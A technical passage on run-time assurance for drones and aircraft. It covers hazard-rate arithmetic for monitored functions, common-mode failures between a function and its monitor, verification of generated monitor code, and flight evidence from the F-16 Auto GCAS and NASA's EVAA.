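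Their own case study shows how limited the evidence can be. An airliner's engine overheated after take-off and shut down because of a faulty fuel metering unit. The existing diagnostic system had identified this fault as a possible cause, but with too low a probability to trigger a warning. The team searched the aircraft's last 50 flights for earlier symptoms, such as slow engine starts, and added them to the system. The new version identified the fault 20 to 30 flights before the shutdown, but they tested it on the same 50 flights in which they had found the symptoms. They do not report how often it would report a fault in a healthy unit, and they acknowledge that one event may be statistically insufficient.

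### When the diagnosis is itself unproven

A critic can object that health management undermines the main advantage of run-time assurance. The original argument needs no failure rate for the untrusted function. Once the threshold depends on the drone's health, the argument also requires that

estimated braking ≤ true braking

whenever the monitor may have to act. If a neural network produces the estimate, the applicant again needs a failure rate for a neural network. Adding a second monitor to check the network only moves the problem if that monitor relies on another unproven estimate.

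The objection is weaker for fixed probabilistic models. A Bayesian network with fixed probabilities always gives the same answer to the same readings, and developers can verify its code in the ordinary way, but the probabilities themselves remain unproven. Srivastava and colleagues keep the reasoning software separate from the model of faults so that the software can serve several aircraft. They also want to update the model from fleet data, and each update would need new evidence. According to them, civil aviation did not permit machine learning in highly critical uses in 2011.

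The regress ends if an assured measurement can limit the quantity that matters. The drone does this by comparing commanded with measured deceleration, which requires no diagnosis. If that measurement is accurate enough to check the neural network, it is also accurate enough to set the threshold, and the network can be used just to plan repairs. But a gentle braking test does not prove that full braking is available, because some motors fail only under full load.

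It is harder to show that prognosis can be trusted, because no sensor can measure the braking that will be available in five minutes. The applicant can replace the learned forecast with a limit, taken from component tests, on how fast the part can deteriorate. That limit will be pessimistic, and it does not cover sudden failures.

### Letting health information only shrink the envelope

A designer may reply that an unproven health function is harmless if it can only make the monitor more cautious. The monitor would use either the approved threshold or the one based on the health estimate, whichever is larger. The FAA accepts a similar asymmetry in maintenance, where operators commonly tighten alert levels but may relax them only if the health function has approval for credit.

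Whether the reply works depends on the approved threshold. A threshold of 108 m already allows for a weak motor, so the health function adds protection only against worse faults. If the threshold is 73 m, a missed fault leaves it too short for the drone, and the rule against enlarging the envelope does not help.

A threshold between the two is more useful. Suppose 99% of braking faults leave at least 3 m/s² of deceleration, for which 92 m is enough. With an approved threshold of 92 m, the health function has to detect only the remaining 1%, and it can miss one in 50 of those instead of one in 5,000. Detecting about 150 severe faults without a miss would support that claim. That many faults would still take 150 million hours to occur in service, but engineers could plausibly create 150 varied examples on a rig. The applicant also has to justify the 99% figure.

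The rule also means that after a false warning, the monitor cannot restore a limit in flight without a measurement that meets the monitor's own assurance level, because restoring the limit enlarges the envelope. Without such a measurement, the smaller envelope must stay in force until mechanics have inspected the drone.

A false shrinkage makes the monitor more cautious, but it can still cause an accident. Suppose the drone is 2.5 km from its base, flying at 15 m/s with 300 seconds of battery left. It can get home in 167 seconds. If the health function wrongly reports only 150 seconds of battery, the base appears out of reach, and the monitor orders a landing on whatever lies below. If this happened once in 280 hours and one such landing in 1,000 killed someone, false shrinkages would cause about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour.

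Shrinking the permitted operating range can also leave no safe state. The Cessna in the FAA study needs at least 80 knots with its flaps up, so a false report of structural damage that lowered its maximum speed to 75 knots would leave the autopilot with no permitted speed. Similarly, a false report that a parachute has failed could stop the monitor from using the only recovery that would have worked.

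The applicant therefore has to check that every reduction the health function can order leaves a usable envelope, and that the aircraft can enter that envelope safely from wherever it is when the order comes. For responses that the aircraft cannot undo, such as landing away from base or shutting down an engine, the design should require confirmation from an independent measurement if time allows.

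## Estimating how much risk the monitor removes

A false health warning that makes a drone land away from its base exposes people to a danger that they would not have faced without the warning. Any needless intervention can do the same, so the applicant has to count the risk that a monitor adds as well as the risk that it removes:

hazard rate = (dangerous behaviour rate × chance that the monitor or recovery fails) + (nuisance intervention rate × chance that an intervention causes harm).

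Suppose the untrusted function behaves dangerously once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor or the recovery function fails on one such occasion in 1,000. Suppose also that a nuisance intervention occurs once in 100 hours and that one in 10,000 of these causes harm. Then

hazard rate = 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ + 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Without the monitor, the rate would be 10⁻³, so the monitor removes 99.8% of the risk. On the FAA's scale, the remaining rate is low enough for a failure condition with major effects (10⁻⁵) but not for one with hazardous effects (10⁻⁷).

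If the monitor and recovery function became ten times better at handling dangerous behaviour, the total would fall only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, because nuisance interventions would still contribute 10⁻⁶. The total could even rise to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ if the applicant achieved the improvement by moving the trigger threshold and tripled the number of nuisance interventions as a result. With one nuisance intervention every 100 hours, the total could reach 10⁻⁹ only if fewer than one in ten million of them caused harm.

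The formula leaves out lost missions. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) measures these separately as availability cost, alongside the safety a monitor adds and the hazard that remains.

### When the function and the monitor fail in the same conditions

The calculation is correct only if the monitor's chance of failure refers to the occasions when the function misbehaves. An average over all flying time can be far too optimistic. Suppose an aircraft spends 1% of its time in fog, which makes the work harder for both the function and the monitor:

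| Conditions | Share of time | Function failures per hour | Share of failures the monitor misses | Undetected failures, per hour of all flying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 5 × 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No fog | 99% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Average over time, or total | 100% | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻³ | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Both averages are close to the 10⁻³ of the first example, and multiplying them gives 10⁻⁶. The true rate of undetected failures is 25 times higher because about half of the function's failures happen in fog, where the monitor misses one in 20. Overall, the monitor misses about one failure in 40, not one in 1,000. With nuisance interventions included, the hazard rate is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is too high even for major effects.

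In general, the chance that two fallible channels fail together is the product of their average failure probabilities plus a covariance, which measures how much the same situations are difficult for both (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*). In the fog example, the product is 10⁻⁶ and the covariance is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. Assessors rarely know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

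The covariance disappears if the monitor works equally well in all conditions. A satellite-navigation monitor that missed one failure in 1,000 regardless of fog would bring undetected failures back to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is a numerical argument for giving the monitor its own sensors. The applicant could instead exclude fog from the operational design domain and give up 1% of the flying time. Undetected failures would then fall to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, provided that the aircraft stayed out of fog. If it still flew in one of every 20 foggy hours, that would add 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, five times the risk in clear air. Both remedies also require somebody to have recognised that fog impairs the system and its monitor alike.

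Engineers have long distrusted claims that separately written programs fail independently. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, observe that engineers rarely examine such claims as closely for checkers, probably because a checker is simple and does a different job from the program it checks. They show that failures of the checker and the program can also be dependent.

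### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is safe. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it had no faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might plausibly have claimed that it had no design faults.

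Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. (They leave random hardware failures aside.) Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Their proof has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, because either a working A or a perfect B would shut down the reactor.
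2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B either contains a fault or does not, whatever the current demand. Its imperfection therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand, and the joint probability is p_A × p_B.

In the fog example, learning that the monitor has failed raises the probability of fog, and fog raises the probability that the function fails. Learning that the monitor's design contains a fault does not change the probability of fog, so the covariance does not arise. The second step is pessimistic, however, because it gives an imperfect monitor no credit for the failures it would catch.

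For an aircraft function that operates continuously, a failure rate replaces p_A. If the function fails at 10⁻³ per hour and the monitor has a 10⁻³ probability of imperfection, the bound on undetected failures is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The number is the same as the missed-failure part of the first example, but the risk is different because every aircraft in the fleet has the same monitor design. There is a 99.9% chance that the design is perfect and no aircraft ever has an undetected failure, and a 0.1% chance that it is imperfect and the fleet could have one every 1,000 flight hours.

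Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, takes up that difficulty. If assessors are 90% confident that each of ten aircraft types has fault-free software, they should expect one type to have a fault. They therefore also need evidence that faulty software would survive for a useful time. He writes the probability of surviving n flight hours as

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ,

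where p is the probability that the software is fault-free and f is its chance of failing in any one hour if it is faulty. For p above 0.9, he reports a worst-case result in which the part of the formula for faulty software stays well above zero if the failure-free hours already flown exceed a tenth of n. A claim about 10⁹ hours would then need 10⁸ hours of experience. But a manufacturer can begin with a claim about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and use those months to support the next claim.

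#### Where the probability of imperfection comes from

Evidence that the channel may be perfect includes a formal specification of the critical properties, a proof that the code meets it, and tests without failures. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim of perfection, and the developer must then replace the channel. Littlewood and Rushby also count the ordinary work for DO-178B or DO-178C as evidence. They consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. The probability expresses how strongly an assessor believes in the specification, the proof and the tools, and no experiment measures it.

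Beliefs about the two channels can also be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor should wonder whether the monitor's developers misunderstood it too. For Sizewell-type systems, Littlewood and Rushby represent all such doubts with a separate probability C that both channels fail for a common reason. The bound becomes C + p_A × p_B. Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵ because of C. British assessors commonly reject any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a system, and guidance for the nuclear industry recommends 10⁻⁵ as the limit for common-cause faults.

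Another way to handle linked beliefs, from Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 10⁸. This method doesn't assume that the beliefs are independent, but it leaves 15% doubt, which is a lot when a failure would be catastrophic.

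For monitored aircraft functions, Littlewood and Rushby replace C with M₁, the rate of undetected failures caused by anything the function and the monitor share, such as a sensor:

undetected failure rate ≤ M₁ + function's failure rate × p_B.

Littlewood and Rushby think C can be left out because the monitor checks properties taken from the safety case, while the function follows a separate specification, so doubts about one need not extend to the other. An assessor may be less confident, since a hazard missing from the safety case will also be missing from the monitor. They expect suitable design and assurance to keep M₁ small, but without them a shared sensor can account for most of the total. If the monitor and the function both use a position source that is wrong without warning once in 100,000 hours, and each such error causes an undetected failure, M₁ is 10⁻⁵. The total is then 1.1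 × 10⁻⁵, and perfect monitor software would reduce it only to 10⁻⁵.

#### Which monitors qualify

The monitor in the fog example, however, misses one failure in 20 in fog, so it is certainly imperfect. That makes p_B equal to 1, and the bound then shows no reduction in risk from using the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby draw the same distinction. How well a monitored quantity indicates danger varies from one occasion to the next, so an engineer has to describe it by a failure rate, not a probability of perfection. The argument therefore suits a geofence monitor with a separately assured position source much better than a monitor that judges camera images.

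*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the model to a "quasi-perfect" channel. Rushby describes such software as having a tiny chance of failure from any faults it contains. A 5% miss rate in fog is far from tiny, so the extension would not help here.

Rushby is more hopeful about learned functions. He proposes coding the rules of safe flying and driving as a set of simple monitors, and thinks these would "surely have prevented" three fatal crashes of partly or fully automated cars. In one, the car did not detect a truck crossing its path. A monitor would have had to detect that truck, and Rushby says the monitor would need an unequivocal assessment of the situation, possibly from the same sensors. The rule against driving into a truck is easy to verify, but applying it requires solving the same perception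 problem that the car failed to solve.

### How false activations enter

Littlewood and Rushby treat false activations in the same way as missed failures. Their rate is at most

M₂ + (false activation rate of an imperfect monitor × probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect),

where M₂ covers shared causes. The probability of imperfection needs its own evidence, because a monitor that raised an alarm all the time would never miss a failure. They then multiply the rates of missed failures and false activations by their respective costs and add the results. If false activations are very harmful, they suggest that the probability of imperfection may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Tests can relax this. If testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would activate falsely no more than once in 1,000 hours, a probability of 10⁻³ may be enough, and M₂ aside, the bound is 10⁻⁶ false activations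 per hour.

The first example assumed 10⁻² nuisance interventions per hour, which is 10,000 times as many. The gap arises because even a fault-free monitor can intervene needlessly. The drone's monitor brakes at 73 m in case the function accelerates towards the boundary, even if the function was about to brake by itself. That monitor may be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, since it follows its rule exactly, and more proof about its code would not prevent these interventions. To reduce the harm, the designer needs a better rule or a gentler response.

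### When a better function makes the monitor less useful

Popov and Strigini explain that the share of failures a monitor catches can change as the function improves, because the function then makes different errors. An applicant who measures that share once and keeps using the figure may therefore misjudge how much the monitor helps. Consider a program that must calculate the sine of an angle to within 5%, and a checker that rejects any result above 1. If all the program's errors are results above 1, the checker catches every one. If the developers then remove those errors but introduce a few wrong results below 1, the program fails less often, but the same checker catches none of the failures.

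Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove the car, and they saved five versions of the network at successive stages of training. The monitor used conventional code and a simulated laser scanner to detect obstacles, and braked if the car came too close to one. Each version drove 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 routes, four traffic conditions and four random seeds.

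They ran every trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. Then they replayed the trip and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, so that an earlier false alarm couldn't change what happened. This showed whether the monitor could prevent that particular crash. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which were the two safest without a monitor.

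| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Share of crashes prevented, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

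In every traffic condition, version 5 was safer by itself but less safe with the monitor. With twice the vehicles, it crashed 26% less often alone but 18% more often with the monitor. The mistakes that training removed were mostly ones the monitor could already handle. The rate of crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.52 to 0.31 per km, while the rate of those it could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20.

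An engineer who combined version 5's lower crash rate with the monitor's success on version 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the four conditions. The simulations gave 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

The fall in the share of crashes prevented is the most certain result. Each version had at most 600 crashes in each traffic condition, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the 4% increase in default traffic could easily be chance. The 18% increase is also less certain, although all four conditions show an increase. The cars crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers as proof that the effect can occur, not as a forecast for real vehicles.

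The experiment also left out harm from false alarms, which the monitor raised in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's time steps. At ten steps a second, that is roughly two to six alerts a minute, though several in a row may belong to the same alarm. A real car that braked for each one would risk being hit from behind, so the second half of the hazard formula could matter a great deal. Terrosi and colleagues proposed including such accidents in later work and repeating the study with better-trained networks, but no follow-up appears to have been published.

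They conclude that developers must reassess the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. This matters for the claim that an applicant can upgrade the untrusted function without renewing the whole safety case. A monitor proved safe against any command, like the drone's, is less vulnerable to such changes than the one in the experiment. Retraining does not change its probability of perfection, but it can change how often the drone meets conditions outside the proof's assumptions. For instance, a new planner that flies close to the boundary in gusty weather will depend more often on the assumed limit on wind.

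### What can be measured and what rests on judgement

Each number in the first example needs its own evidence. The table gives the shortest test without an adverse event that would support it with 95% confidence:

| Quantity | Value | Test required |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour rate | 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 hours without dangerous behaviour |
| Chance that the monitor or recovery fails | 10⁻³ | 3,000 dangerous situations, all handled safely |
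| Nuisance intervention rate | 10⁻² per hour | 300 hours without a nuisance intervention |
| Chance that an intervention causes harm | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 nuisance interventions without harm |

An ordinary test programme can estimate the two hourly rates. In normal flying, however, 3,000 dangerous situations or 30,000 nuisance interventions would take three million hours to occur. Three million hours without an accident would also demonstrate an accident rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour directly. Dividing the risk into factors therefore saves time only if engineers can provoke the events deliberately, and they must then judge whether the provoked events resemble those that occur in normal flying.

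*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) makes that judgement visible in a formula. It bounds the chance of a missed fault by

δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV,

where δ is the miss rate for which the designer calibrates the monitor, N is the number of recorded faults used for calibration, and TV measures how much faults in operation differ from the recorded ones. With δ at 0.1% and 999 recorded faults, the first two parts add up to 0.2%. If TV is 5%, the bound rises to 5.2%, and more recordings of the same kind will not reduce it. The recordings cannot reveal TV either, because it depends on faults that have not happened yet.

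*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit over a whole run. The monitor checks a function of the system's state whose expected value should fall over time. A false alarm here is one raised while this mathematical condition still held, so a correct alarm could still cause a nuisance intervention. The paper does not help estimate the dangerous behaviour rate, and the monitor's accuracy still has to be measured experimentally.

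Terrosi and colleagues measured dangerous behaviour by letting the car crash in simulation. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical method for estimating how often a network will fail, without access to its internals. They make small random changes to an input, record the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer after each change, and fit a normal distribution to the results. On collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons, their estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1%.

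Such a method estimates failures per input, but the hazard formula uses failures per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every wrong output were dangerous, and errors were independent, a rate of 10⁻³ per hour would allow about three wrong outputs in 100 million images. Estimating a rate that small depends on the extreme tail of the fitted distribution, where a poor fit matters most. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption of a normal distribution does not hold for every kind of input.

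The probability that the monitor is imperfect, the rate of failures from shared causes, and the completeness of the list of difficult conditions all rest mainly on judgement, but an assessor can check how the result changes if a judgement is wrong. For example, Littlewood and Rushby consider both 10⁻³ and 10⁻² credible for the monitor's probability of imperfection. Using 10⁻² instead of 10⁻³ raises the bound on undetected failures from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. Adding the nuisance interventions from the first example brings the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is at the limit for major effects.

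## Testing the monitored system on the ground and in flight

A risk estimate for a monitored aircraft assumes that the monitor's rule is right, that its code follows the rule, and that the aircraft responds as the rule expects. No single test covers all of this, so the applicant works through a series of steps. For the drone with its 73 m trigger threshold, they are:

| Step | What it shows | An error it would not reveal |
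|---|---|---|
| 1. Validate the envelope | The drone brakes as hard as the threshold assumes | A wrong formula in the monitor |
| 2. Prove the monitor's logic | The rule stops the drone in time, whatever the untrusted function commands | A position that arrives in feet instead of metres |
| 3. Check the generated code | The program follows the rule for every input | A mistake in the rule |
| 4. Test the timing | Sensing, switching and the start of braking take no more than half a second | A delay too rare to occur during the test |
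| 5. Inject faults | The system copes with every fault on a list | A fault that nobody listed |
| 6. Simulate hostile behaviour | A determined search finds no commands that defeat the monitor | A physical effect missing from the simulator |
| 7. Fly | The parts work together on a real aircraft | A failure too rare to occur during the campaign |

Testing in this order saves work because later steps use the results of earlier ones. If the braking tests support a deceleration of only 3.5 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the threshold rises from 73 m to 81 m, and engineers have to repeat any work that relied on the old value.

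### The envelope and the monitor's logic

Engineers validate the envelope by braking the drone from several speeds with its heaviest load and weakest permitted battery. If 59 runs all reach 4 m/s², they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of braking manoeuvres in those conditions would do so. Showing this for 99.9% of manoeuvres with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs. Engineers can instead set the guaranteed value well below the worst measurement, which takes fewer runs but makes the threshold longer.

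The proof of the monitor's logic then takes that value as given. It covers every speed, distance and command in the model, which no number of tests could. But in the model, the position is in metres. If the navigation unit supplies the distance to the boundary in feet, a monitor with a threshold of 73 will brake 73 feet (22 m) from the boundary instead of 73 m, and the proof will still be valid. Engineers find this kind of mistake by connecting the real navigation unit and comparing its output with a surveyed position.

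### Checking the generated code

Copilot is a language that NASA uses to write monitors. An engineer describes the dangerous condition using streams, which are sequences of values such as successive temperature readings. A compiler turns the description into a program in C, a common language for onboard software. When the condition holds, the program calls a function supplied by the rest of the system, such as one that switches to a recovery function.

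A compiler error could make the program differ from the description. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks each program the compiler produces. This takes less effort than proving the compiler correct for all programs, and the project took just under a year.

Their running example is a thermostat that averages five temperature readings. It turns the heating on if the average is below 18° and off if it is above 21°. The description treats the readings as an endless sequence, while the C program keeps only five and overwrites the oldest each time. CopilotVerifier proves three things:

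1. At the start, the program's memory contains the same values as the streams.
2. If the two match at any moment, they still match one step later, whatever the next reading is.
3. At every step, both call the same functions with the same values.

Together these imply that the program and the description behave identically for as long as they run. The tool breaks the proof into small logical statements and passes them to an automated solver. One step of the thermostat produces 44 statements, of which 10 compare stored values, 30 confirm that the program never reads outside its allotted memory, and 4 compare the function calls.

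The tool found several bugs in Copilot itself, which its developers have fixed. For example, the generated code returned 1 for the sign of zero, which Copilot defines as 0. A monitor that used the sign of a drone's speed to tell whether the drone was approaching a boundary would have treated a hovering drone as moving.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones carrying monitors checked in this way. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. To justify flying them, the team supplemented the proof with random tests and memory measurements to show that the monitors would not crash and would stay within time and memory limits.

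#### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only the C program, so the applicant still depends on the compiler that turns C into machine code. CopilotVerifier analyses the code with compiler optimisation switched off, so a developer who flies an optimised version has to trust that the optimisation changed nothing important. The proof also assumes that the functions the monitor calls do not overwrite its memory. In a run-time assurance system, someone has to verify separately that the switch meets this assumption.

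For calculations with decimal fractions, the tool normally checks only that the program and the description apply the same operations in the same order. It does not calculate the results, so it would not detect a rounding problem common to both.

The tool also cannot check whether the description is what the engineer needed. The thermostat program calculates its average before it stores the newest reading, so it acts on readings one to five steps old. The description contains the same delay, so the proof correctly confirms that the two agree. The delay hardly matters for heating, but if an engineer reused the design to smooth a drone's position at ten readings a second, the average would show where the drone had been 0.3 seconds earlier. At 20 m/s the error is 6 m, more than the 5 m allowed for the drone's total position error.

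Scott and colleagues are still working to make the evidence acceptable to auditors. The tool can attach a plain description to each of its logical statements, so that an auditor can follow the argument from a requirement to the solver's result. Torens and colleagues, who have a similar aim, examine how monitors generated from another monitoring language, RTLola, could meet DO-178C's objectives, particularly tracing code back to requirements. RTLola's tools also calculate how much memory a monitor will use before it runs, whereas Langley's team had to measure this.

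### Timing, faults and hostile commands

Timing tests must run on the computer that will fly, with the untrusted function under its heaviest load. Engineers record how long each part of the response takes and compare the longest total with the half second budgeted. If one monitoring cycle in a million takes too long, then at ten cycles a second this happens about once every 28 hours, and a one-hour test has less than a 4% chance of including it. If the processor allows engineers to calculate an upper limit on running time, that limit is better evidence than the longest measurement.

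Torens and colleagues also point to ARP 6539, an industry guide to verifying monitors in flight control systems. Its analysis covers reaction time, the time a monitor waits to confirm a fault, and resistance to nuisance interventions.

Fault injection often exposes a delay that the budget left out. Suppose the drone's position reading freezes at 74 m from the boundary while it flies at 20 m/s, and the input manager rejects a frozen reading after one second. By then the drone is 54 m away. Deciding, switching and tilting take another 0.3 seconds, or 6 m, leaving 48 m for a stop that needs 50 m. The drone crosses the boundary at 4 m/s even though the untrusted function never accelerated. The proof did not cover this case because it assumed the position was never more than 0.2 seconds old. The designer can reject frozen readings sooner or lengthen the threshold.

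To simulate hostile behaviour, engineers replace the untrusted function with a program that tries to defeat the monitor. Random commands rarely produce the worst case. The 73 m threshold is based on full acceleration throughout the half-second delay, and a program that picks one of ten acceleration levels at random every tenth of a second will choose the highest five times in a row only once in 100,000 attempts on average. A search that starts from near misses and adjusts the commands to reduce the remaining margin will find this case much sooner.

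The hostile program should also send the switch malformed commands and try to provoke chatter. It could also fly hard for ten minutes so that the motors overheat, and then head for the boundary. If heat weakens the braking but the simulator always uses 4 m/s², the simulated drone will stop in time even though the real one may not. Engineers can also study a defective version of the real function, as Collins did with a taxiing network trained only on morning images, but such a function is not designed to find the monitor's weak points.

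### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-documented flight experience comes from the F-16's Auto GCAS, which keeps a pilot from flying the aircraft into the ground. Its envelope is the airspace clear of terrain. The system starts a roll and 5g pull-up when its simulated recovery would barely clear the terrain, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot can override the system.

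The designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* explains that doing no harm means the system must not cause a loss of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Not interfering means it must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation without triggering a recovery.

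To avoid nuisance interventions, the system must begin a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, a limit derived from pilots' own late recoveries. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the system avoiding nuisance interventions, recoveries like those they would have flown, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

#### The test campaign

Airman Magazine reports that the test flights ended in autumn 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries with no failures. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives about 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours, or more than eleven an hour. The last flight crossed Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada, so the campaign included real, steep terrain.

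If every recovery was an independent trial under the same conditions, 1,670 successes would give 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 attempts. That is a good result for a flight campaign, but it applies only to recoveries like those the pilots provoked.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable F-16 into the ground. This is not a success rate in service, because *Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes* (Cragg, 2009) attributed the same percentage to a NASA test director five years before the Air Force began fitting the system to its fleet.

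#### Aircraft and pilots saved

The laboratory officially credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, but the difference may only reflect when each organisation updated its page. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026).

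These saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of emergencies in which it failed. The system was working in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the project on the basis of a study of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that study and found that it also lacked denominators. He obtained the flying hours and showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated.

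Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 crashes of this type in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. That is two to three crashes a year, compared with about one save a year since 2014. The ratio does not measure effectiveness either, because fleet size, flying hours and the share of aircraft with the system all changed.

### From a human pilot to a learned controller

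The F-16 record supports the architecture because the recovery does not depend on who or what was flying. If a neural network flew the aircraft through the same states, the evidence that Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path correctly, starts the recovery in time and clears the terrain would still apply.

A neural network would probably fly through different states than a human pilot and need rescuing more often. Suppose 600 F-16s each fly 200 hours a year and the whole fleet needs one rescue a year. If Auto GCAS failed in one recovery out of 1,000, the fleet would lose an aircraft this way about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller needed a rescue every 100 hours, there would be 1,200 recoveries a year, and Auto GCAS would fail more than once a year at the same failure rate.

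Human pilots also help the system. Auto GCAS warns the pilot before it acts, and a conscious pilot can respond and make the automatic recovery unnecessary. In Lockheed Martin's account of one save, a student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder than the system was. A pilot who has just escaped a crash is also unlikely to dive at the ground again, whereas a learned controller might do so as soon as it regained control.

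The nuisance criterion is also specific to people, because it reflects how close to the ground F-16 pilots were willing to fly. A controller trained only to win a dogfight may fly closer, and the monitor would then intervene every time, even if the controller was about to pull up. An applicant who wants to use the F-16 record for a learned controller should therefore measure how often that controller triggers the monitor, and test recoveries from the states that trigger it.

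### NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture

After the fighter work, NASA adapted ground-collision avoidance to small drones and then combined it with other protections. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe the result, the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). Four of its protective functions select emergency manoeuvres:

- avoiding the ground
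- avoiding other aircraft
- making a forced landing
- returning from beyond a geofence

Three others request a new route before an emergency develops, to avoid breaching a geofence, stay clear of traffic or keep a distance from obstacles.

Each function outputs a proposed action for the aircraft and how serious the consequences would be if nothing were done. A module that NASA calls the moral compass gives control to the function with the most serious consequence. Its rules determine when safety takes priority over the mission and when protecting people takes priority over saving the aircraft. For example, a drone with a failing engine might have to give up a runway it could reach only by flying over a crowd.

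The choice between the functions needs its own tests, because testing each function alone would miss a case in which the forced-landing function steers the drone into the path of another aircraft. The seven functions form 21 pairs, or 42 if the order in which they trigger matters, and testers also have to vary the stated consequences.

EVAA influenced ASTM F3269 directly. By Hook and Skoog's account, the FAA took an interest in the work, and ASTM set up a working group to capture the concept in the standard's first edition. NASA's own design has four features that the standard's published diagram lacks:

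- It has several monitors, which may request different actions.
- An integrity manager replaces the input manager. Besides comparing sensor data, it checks the system's own health and monitors the outer loop.
- A second switch decides what to do when that integrity degrades, so that the safety monitors can keep working in an emergency.
- The recovery function is split. The monitors request a manoeuvre, a separate component translates the request, and an existing autopilot flies it.

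The last feature saves development work, but the recovery then depends on an autopilot that the applicant also has to assure.

For flight tests, NASA chose the HQ-90, a drone that can weigh up to 115 pounds at take-off and fly for 12 hours. EVAA ran on its own processor, and a safety pilot had a separate radio link. Hook and Skoog describe the test arrangement but don't report how many interventions or failures occurred. EVAA is therefore better evidence for how to organise several monitors than for how reliably they work together.

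### Learned controllers on the X-62A

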